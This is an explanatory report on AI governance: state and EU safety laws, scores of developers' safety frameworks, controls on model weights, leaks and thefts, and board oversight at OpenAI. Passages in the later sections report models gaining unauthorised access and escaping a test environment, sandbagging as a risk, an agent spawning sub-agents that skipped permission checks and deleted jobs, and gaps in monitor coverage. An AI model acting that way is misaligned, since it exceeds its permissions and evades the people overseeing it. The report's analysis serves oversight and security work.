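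Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to include a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls", a phrase that appears in neither of the other two laws. The Act doesn't define the phrase, except to add that the assessment covers whether the developer has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out its obligations. An auditor trained on COSO might examine everything from the board to the access logs. Levi and colleagues read the phrase more narrowly, as controls for complying with the Act. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as a test of whether companies comply with their own standards. If so, the audit of a developer with a minimal framework will cover little.

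### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

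Under the chapter's ten commitments, signatories write a safety framework, identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and adopt safety and security measures. They also report on each model to the EU's AI Office, allocate responsibility for risk within the company, report serious incidents and keep documentation. The code is more explicit about governance than the state laws. Notably, it requires someone to give the board assurance about systemic risk.

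The EU's penalties are also much larger than California's. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

| | Starts | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
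|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | The same developers, for models they develop, deploy or operate in New York | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
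| EU code | August 2025 | Companies that sign, while the AI Act also binds those that do not | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act |

### Counting the requirements

The next table sorts the requirements by the eight basic controls. The counting rule for the state laws is as follows:

- Each of the ten framework topics counts as one requirement, and so does every other separate duty on a large developer.
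- Deadlines, formats and exceptions do not count separately. Registration, fees, optional steps and duties on officials or auditors do not count at all.
- A requirement belongs to a basic control if a company with no AI models would recognise it as that control. Everything else is AI-specific.

The three state laws share eighteen requirements. Ten are topics that a developer's framework must cover. The other eight require developers to review the framework every year, explain changes to it, publish basic facts about each new model, publish summaries of the model's risks, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, avoid misleading statements, explain any redactions and keep the full text, and report critical incidents. The EU code's commitments are much broader than these requirements, so each counts once, under its main subject, and the EU column isn't directly comparable with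 the others.

| Class | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval of exceptional actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete records | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Informed, independent board | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal audit | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Route for bad news | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
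| Basic control, type not specified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI-specific duties | 14 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| **Total** | **23** | **18** | **27** | **10** |

Basic controls make up 9 of the 23 requirements in California (39%), 4 of 18 in New York (22%) and 13 of 27 in Illinois (48%). The number of AI-specific duties is the same in all three states. Illinois legislators added an audit to California's list and removed nothing about thresholds or evaluations, so in this case at least, detailed rules did not displace basic controls.

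Several of these classifications are generous. The three Illinois entries under internal audit are for its outside audit, which does a similar job but does not report to the board. Each state's approval entry is for a duty to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding to release a model, and no state names anyone who must give approval. "Type not specified" covers a framework topic called "internal governance practices", which a developer could satisfy with either a strong audit department or a written paragraph describing a committee.

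The AI-specific class is also loosely defined. It includes the ban on misleading statements and the duty to report incidents, which both have counterparts in other industries. Counting them as basic controls would raise California's share to 11 of 23. A zero for the EU code means only that none of its commitments is mainly about that control. Its security commitment, for example, could involve several of these controls.

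A count of clauses also doesn't measure how much each requirement matters or how much work it takes. In California, posting a notice about employees' rights counts as one requirement, and so does defining and assessing capability thresholds, which could take a research team months. The Illinois audit could matter more than most of the other rows combined.

### How the companies' own frameworks score

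A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked little except its reputation, but SB 53 now makes this a violation for large developers.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, first published their study of these frameworks in December 2025. The figures here come from a 2026 revision. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. A criterion scored 0% if the framework didn't mention it and 100% if the framework met it to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results.

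Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision anyone had written on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores that bear most directly on basic controls were also mostly low:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
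| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Governance as a whole | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Internal challenge to management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 75% on reporting risks to senior management and the board, while xAI scored 0%. Of these areas, scores were lowest in internal audit, where seven of the twelve companies scored 0% and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

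These scores only partly support the complaint that frameworks neglect basic controls in favour of AI-specific rules. Most frameworks scored poorly in every group, and the median for governance (20%) was about the same as for identifying risks (16%), analysing them (17%) and reducing them (21%). Governance was Anthropic's highest-scoring group but the lowest for both Google DeepMind and Meta.

The groups differ more in how much they could improve quickly. A company that copied its competitors' best provisions would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If so, a developer has less excuse for lacking an internal audit function than for being unable to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

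The AI-specific parts of the frameworks are also less detailed than they are reputed to be. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. xAI was unusually specific about the harm it wanted to prevent, which was misuse causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

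The study scores companies' documents, and their practice may be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. But Google's parent company and Meta are listed companies with long-established audit committees, so a low score may only mean that their AI frameworks don't mention these committees. Three of the study's six authors also helped write the standard it applies, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

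Companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in many statements about its own actions. A month later Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Both changes lowered the scores, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development and came with a long public explanation. The study scored the previous version, so its figures for Anthropic are out of date. SB 53 may make unexplained revisions rarer, because it now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

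### Publishing a control and having someone check it

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes a division of labour in which the state trusts developers, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

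SB 53 requires much more disclosure than verification. Developers must publish their frameworks and risk summaries, but the Act requires no audit and gives officials no right to inspect a developer's systems or records. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that companies send it, and the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes misleading statements. Before acting, either office would usually have to learn of a problem from the company itself, a whistleblower or the press. The public will learn more from the anonymised incident summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce each year from January 2027.

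A developer might promise in its published framework that two people will approve every request for access to the weights, but the second approver might have started clicking "yes" without reading the requests. The framework would still describe the policy accurately. Nobody outside the company would notice the lapse unless they sampled the approvals, and SB 53 does not require anyone to do that.

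American financial law had a similar gap. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act required accounting controls in 1977, but Congress didn't require yearly outside testing of them until Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002. SB 53 is weaker than the 1977 law in one respect, since it mostly requires developers to describe their controls, without specifying what the controls must achieve. But the states are moving faster than Congress did. Illinois enacted its audit requirement nine months after California passed SB 53, although the first audits are still more than a year away.

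Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question for the state. One co-author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, which are all interested parties.

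### The case for AI-specific rules

Defenders of AI-specific rules reply that capability evaluations test for hazards that no ordinary control would find, because the danger is in the model itself and basic controls mostly govern the people who handle it. Even a developer with perfect records and a well-informed board would have to test its next model to learn whether it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

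Stelling and colleagues describe four ways AI differs from older dangerous industries, where safety practices improved as people learned from accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them. Capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, before safeguards are ready. A model might hide its capabilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or get around the restrictions on its use. Companies may also feel strong competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety.

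The first three are good reasons for specialised rules. Sandbagging is particularly hard for ordinary controls to catch, because two honest employees could run a test correctly, record the result accurately and still be wrong about the model. Ziosi and her co-authors add that some of these risks are already real, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Competitive pressure is a much more familiar problem. WorldCom's finance staff were under pressure to meet a revenue target, and independent boards and auditors exist partly to resist such pressure.

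The same study suggests that some of the AI-specific rules need more detail. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. None scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and nine scored 0%.

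## Who can reach the model weights?

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the protections. That choice matters because weights are like a bearer asset, which in practice belongs to whoever holds it. FTX's private keys were an extreme example, since anyone who copied one could move the coins. A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its weights. The filters around its public model run on its own servers, so they don't restrict the stolen copy, and a thief can often train away the refusals built into the model itself.

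Theft of model weights is harder for the owner to notice than theft of cryptocurrency. When a thief uses a stolen key, the coins leave the owner's account and the blockchain records the transfer. Copying weights leaves the original in place and working, so a developer could check its storage every day and find nothing missing. To detect the theft, it has to look for extra copies and for data leaving its systems.

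Other differences help the developer. A private key fits on a scrap of paper, while the weights of a large model can take up terabytes and need many expensive chips to run. Weights also lose commercial value as better models appear, although an old model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous.

News of a "leak" at an AI company often concerns something other than weights, such as source code or research documents. These can help a rival build a model, but the rival still has to train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, explains that such know-how is harder to protect than weights. It is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and someone can learn some of it from a glance at a screen.

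A stolen API key, the code that lets a program send requests to a model, is a smaller loss than stolen weights because the developer can cancel it. But while the key works, someone can use it to collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company document of that name.

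### Six elementary controls

The first control is an inventory of every copy of the weights. Copies accumulate because training runs save intermediate versions, data centres hold the finished model to serve customers, and researchers want versions to experiment on. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. An inventory stops forgotten copies from being left unguarded.

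The inventory has to track files rather than product names. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because of its hacking ability, and sold Fable 5 to the public with more filters. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

The next control is a short list of the people and systems with access. An attacker can hijack any account that can read the weights, and many of these accounts belong to software. For example, the servers that answer customers have to load the weights, and no employee files a request each time they do. A list of staff alone would leave out these servers.

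Requiring a second employee to approve a person's access to the weights can stop a lone thief or a hacker who has taken over one account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure in which an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request at that moment, and the permission expires automatically. Two colluding employees could still defeat this, and so could one thief whose colleague approves requests without checking them carefully.

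Because model weights are so large, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer capped all outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security team that long to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten this to between four and five days, with some loss of quality.

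Logs matter more for model weights than for most assets because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The record of who requested access, who approved it and how much data moved may be the only evidence of a theft, so it has to be stored where the people it describes can't edit it. Logs don't prevent theft, but the developer can use them to find out which copy was taken and whose account was used.

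The last control is to close people's accounts on the day they leave or change jobs. Contractors' accounts and API keys need the same treatment. Automatically expiring permissions are a useful backstop because they end even if an administrator forgets to revoke them.

### RAND's security levels

How well a developer needs to carry out these controls depends on who is trying to reach the weights. The common vocabulary for this comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

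The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 stops organised criminals and insiders. SL4 would withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and SL5 would withstand those states' top-priority operations.

A developer can't reach a security level just by completing a list of measures, because the level describes a result. A developer might have two-party approval, short access lists and good logs, and still fall short of SL3 because one old server bypasses them all. Some authors want firmer requirements at the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, attempts to specify what data centres would need at that level.

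Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but belong to different scales. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to defend against attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and it protects less against insiders than SL3 does.

RAND's later report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), considers who would make developers comply. It examines seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and finds that they depended on four things: an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, more companies had gaps in their security. SB 53 has penalties but hardly any way to verify compliance.

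They then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

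These ratings are forecasts about schemes that do not exist yet, and their accuracy depends on how well the comparison with chemical plants and hospitals holds. Only the government-enforced scheme would require in-person inspections and break-in tests by the government itself, although under self-regulation the government could offer such tests to developers that wanted them. The government-enforced scheme is also the only one whose security requirements include protection against attacks by states. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one scheme over the others. They think the choice should depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be and on whether market pressure is enough to make companies protect themselves.

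### What the developers disclose

Anthropic has published the most detailed account. Its 2025 report on ASL-3 covers two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, central logging of security events, and fake assets that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. According to the report, 5.2% of employees work in security and related roles, near the bottom of a planned range of 5% to 10%. Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work, so some people or systems could still get round the controls.

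Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against attacks by employees, but only by "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has that access or can request it for a limited time. Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision and launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 the same month.

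The standard therefore gives no assurance about the employees best placed to steal the weights. They are still subject to two-party approval, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them. A fraud standard with the same exclusion would not have covered Leeson at Barings or Kerviel at Société Générale, who both had authorised access to the systems they abused.

By spring 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including some research. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters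 to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also retired old configurations and shared services.

Anthropic was still working on these elementary measures about a year after it announced ASL-3, though it deserves credit for saying so. The October 2026 version of its safety roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for a longer list of improvements, on the grounds that security depends on the weakest link and so "we need to get a large number of small things right". These targets are "public goals" rather than commitments, which TheZvi complained about in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

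*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls over the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outside readers can't tell whether two-party approval is one of the controls with a caveat. The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of weak points would help attackers.

In June 2024, OpenAI described similar controls in a post called *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person had to approve access to stored research weights, and the research network allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations.

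The other developers' 2025 frameworks were much less specific about method. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale and recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief who had no state backing. A reader of these three frameworks could not tell whether one employee acting alone could copy the weights.

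None of the five companies' statements gives the most informative numbers: how many people can obtain the weights, how many copies exist, and how often a second approver refuses a request. The last figure would be particularly useful, because an approver who has never refused any requests may not be reading them.

### Thefts and leaks

The best-known leak of model weights happened at Meta. In February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely to recall. Meta had checked who was applying, but everyone it approved received a complete file, and it is hard to see how this limit on access could have held once so many people had a copy. Meta did not suffer much from the leak, since it released the next version for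 almost anyone to download that July.

A smaller leak followed in January 2024 at the French developer Mistral. An employee of a customer with early access posted a compressed version of one of Mistral's models online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the copy was watermarked. Marking each copy is an easy addition to an inventory. The mark can show where a leaked file came from, although it can't undo the leak.

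The most serious criminal case concerned documents about Google's AI supercomputers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and put them in his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The 2024 indictment alleged that he had pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

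A cap on outgoing data would not have caught this, because 2,000 pages at 100 kilobytes each would pass through the ten-megabit limit described earlier in under three minutes. Closing accounts promptly would not have helped either, because Ding took the files while he still worked at Google. The company needed tighter limits on who could open the documents, or a reviewer who asked why an employee was moving work files to a private account for almost a year.

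A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions. He found enough evidence that Ding took the material but not enough that Ding intended or knew it would benefit the Chinese government, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

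Two more recent failures let outsiders use models without giving them the weights. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published an API key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The key gave access to dozens of private models, some apparently built for Elon Musk's other companies. A security firm had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April, although it could have been cancelled in minutes.

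The second failure was at Anthropic. Contractors at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, then used models unrelated to their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. They had access to it for about two weeks with no filter to block biological questions. Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged the access. The company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that nobody took weights or customer data.

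Anthropic disclosed a bigger lapse on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran all its data-labelling contractors' traffic without the biological filters. Roughly 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted, exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer for eleven months. Anthropic later ran a new filter over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the filter flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

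The search is only partly reassuring, because it covered just the transcripts that Anthropic still had. Letting one switch turn off both a control and the log that shows whether the control is working is a basic design fault, like letting a trader keep the records of his own trades.

### Models without their public safeguards

Employees don't need to copy the weights to use a model in ways that the public can't. In October 2026, Fortune's *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a briefing by GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning. Chan told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, but did not name one.

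The companies had already confirmed some of this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off in the July 2026 test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that its models had no cyber safeguards when they gained access to three organisations' computer systems in tests run by an outside evaluator.

Both companies had a good reason to switch the filters off, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter blocks every attempt. But a model tested without filters needs an isolated environment, and at the outside evaluator, somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It has since built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks its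 partners to verify before each evaluation that the environment's only outside connection is to the model.

Monitoring of everyday internal use also had gaps in coverage. Anthropic uses AI monitors to review what its own staff and agents do with its models. The most thorough monitor reviewed 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used software tools. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places all of the cyber incidents in this other traffic. If the monitor picks 0.2% of transcripts at random, and ten transcripts show something alarming, it has about a 2% chance of reviewing any of the ten.

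In another case described in the same commentary, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Colleagues noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own work, but has no monitoring record to check this against. If the agent had copied a file instead, colleagues might not have noticed.

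By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. This answers part of Chan's criticism, at least for Anthropic, though he and Manning were speaking a month later about the whole industry.

### Could basic controls stop a state?

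A developer could do all of this well and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic does not include states that use previously unknown software flaws among the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop, and it said in its August 2026 report that no frontier developer could withstand them. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States needs a national effort to reach that level of security.

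The companies that own the data centres are another weak point. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If those companies' staff can get at the machines, even a perfect access list inside Anthropic does not protect the weights from them. A reader replied that the policy excludes this threat, and the author disagreed. Anthropic requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including approval for access, but it depends on the hosts to carry them out.

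However, none of the incidents described above required a state's resources. The LLaMA leak required only one recipient with the file and an internet connection, the xAI key was on a public website, and the contractors at Anthropic's suppliers found a flaw in a data-collection platform. Prosecutors argued that Ding was working for China's benefit but could not prove it to the judge's satisfaction, and any dishonest employee could have used his method. Better basic controls could have prevented or shortened most of these cases at little cost.

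This reply is weaker than it looks because it rests only on incidents that somebody discovered. Amateurs and careless employees get caught, but a skilled intelligence service tries to leave no trace, and copying a file leaves the original in place. The public record would look much the same if a state had already taken a model's weights. We can tell from the record that developers have failed to stop amateurs and careless employees, but not how often they have faced skilled attackers.

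Defending against a state is also far more burdensome. The surest method is to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, which makes ordinary research slow and awkward. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the lost productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had not given the same attention to physical security.

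The two kinds of defence overlap most in controls on employees. A state that can't get in through the network may bribe or threaten an employee. If two people must approve each request, the state has to recruit both or deceive the second. Anthropic has that rule, but it doesn't claim that its security standard would stop an employee who is working for a state.

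## Can the board see and stop what management does?

Two-party approval restrains an employee who wants to take the model weights, but it does much less to restrain a chief executive, who can usually change the rule, waive it for an urgent project, or release a model that the safety team wanted to test for longer. Only the board has authority over the chief executive. To use it, directors need the facts, independence from the people they oversee, and the power to enforce their decisions when management resists.

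A board can easily miss facts that managers know. In 2015, products from the American ice cream company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had known for years that tests had found the bacteria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of the results. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead because they appeared to have made no effort to set up a system for reporting food safety issues to the board. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors have the same duty. It requires only a good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the system works.

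### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

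Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described one such episode in a 2025 book. Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Another director learned from an employee, in passing, that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the panel's approval.

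Toner's request for the paperwork was a small test of operating effectiveness, and it worked. But the board got most of its evidence from a 52-page memo about Altman, which Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, sent to the outside directors as a self-deleting email. He testified in 2025 that much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had feared what Altman would do if Altman found out. The ordinary reporting system has failed if directors have to learn about the chief executive from screenshots passed to them in secret.

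OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised them for moving fast and giving him no chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review in March 2024, so outsiders can't compare Toner's account with the evidence.

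The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors had explained the dismissal in a few vague sentences, which gave the staff little reason to take their side.

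### OpenAI since the 2025 agreement

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

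The committee's power to delay a model should be easier to use than the power the board tried to use in 2023, which was to dismiss the chief executive. Staff are less likely to revolt over a delay than over a dismissal, and the committee doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its power. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its proceedings were confidential.

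The committee also has to know when there is something to halt. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. In 2024 the chief executive appointed that group's members after consulting the board. Caputo (2024) objected in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the board therefore relied on people the chief executive controlled for the information it needed to oversee him. If the group decided a danger was not serious, it could recommend doing nothing.

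Caputo wanted OpenAI to give its safety groups the kind of protections that agencies such as the Federal Reserve have. The board would ratify appointments to the groups, their members would be hard to dismiss, and their work would have separate funding. He accepted that this would slow the company down, and thought it might still not be enough, given what had happened to the 2023 board.

The strongest criticism of the new arrangement is that the foundation's board is not independent enough of the company's. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the agreement's first year, gives the verdict "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The memorandum gave the foundation a year to add a second director who was not on the company's board, and the foundation did so about six weeks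 before the deadline.

That director was Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026. He is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, so he should be able to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter, the other director who serves only the foundation, can attend them too, so the foundation doesn't have to rely entirely on Altman's summary.

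The critics also list financial conflicts. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. At Enron, Fastow's interest on both sides of a deal was central to the scandal. Directors with no stake in the supplier need to approve the contract and check the price, though an interest of this kind is not evidence of wrongdoing.

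OpenAI says that the nonprofit remains in control and that its stake in the company gives it far more money for its mission. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said in 2024 that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed the company's conflict-of-interest policy. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

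The critics add that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, shortly before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The reorganisation may not have reduced OpenAI's safety work, but the committee would still need to know who now produces the test results it relies on and who those people report to.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

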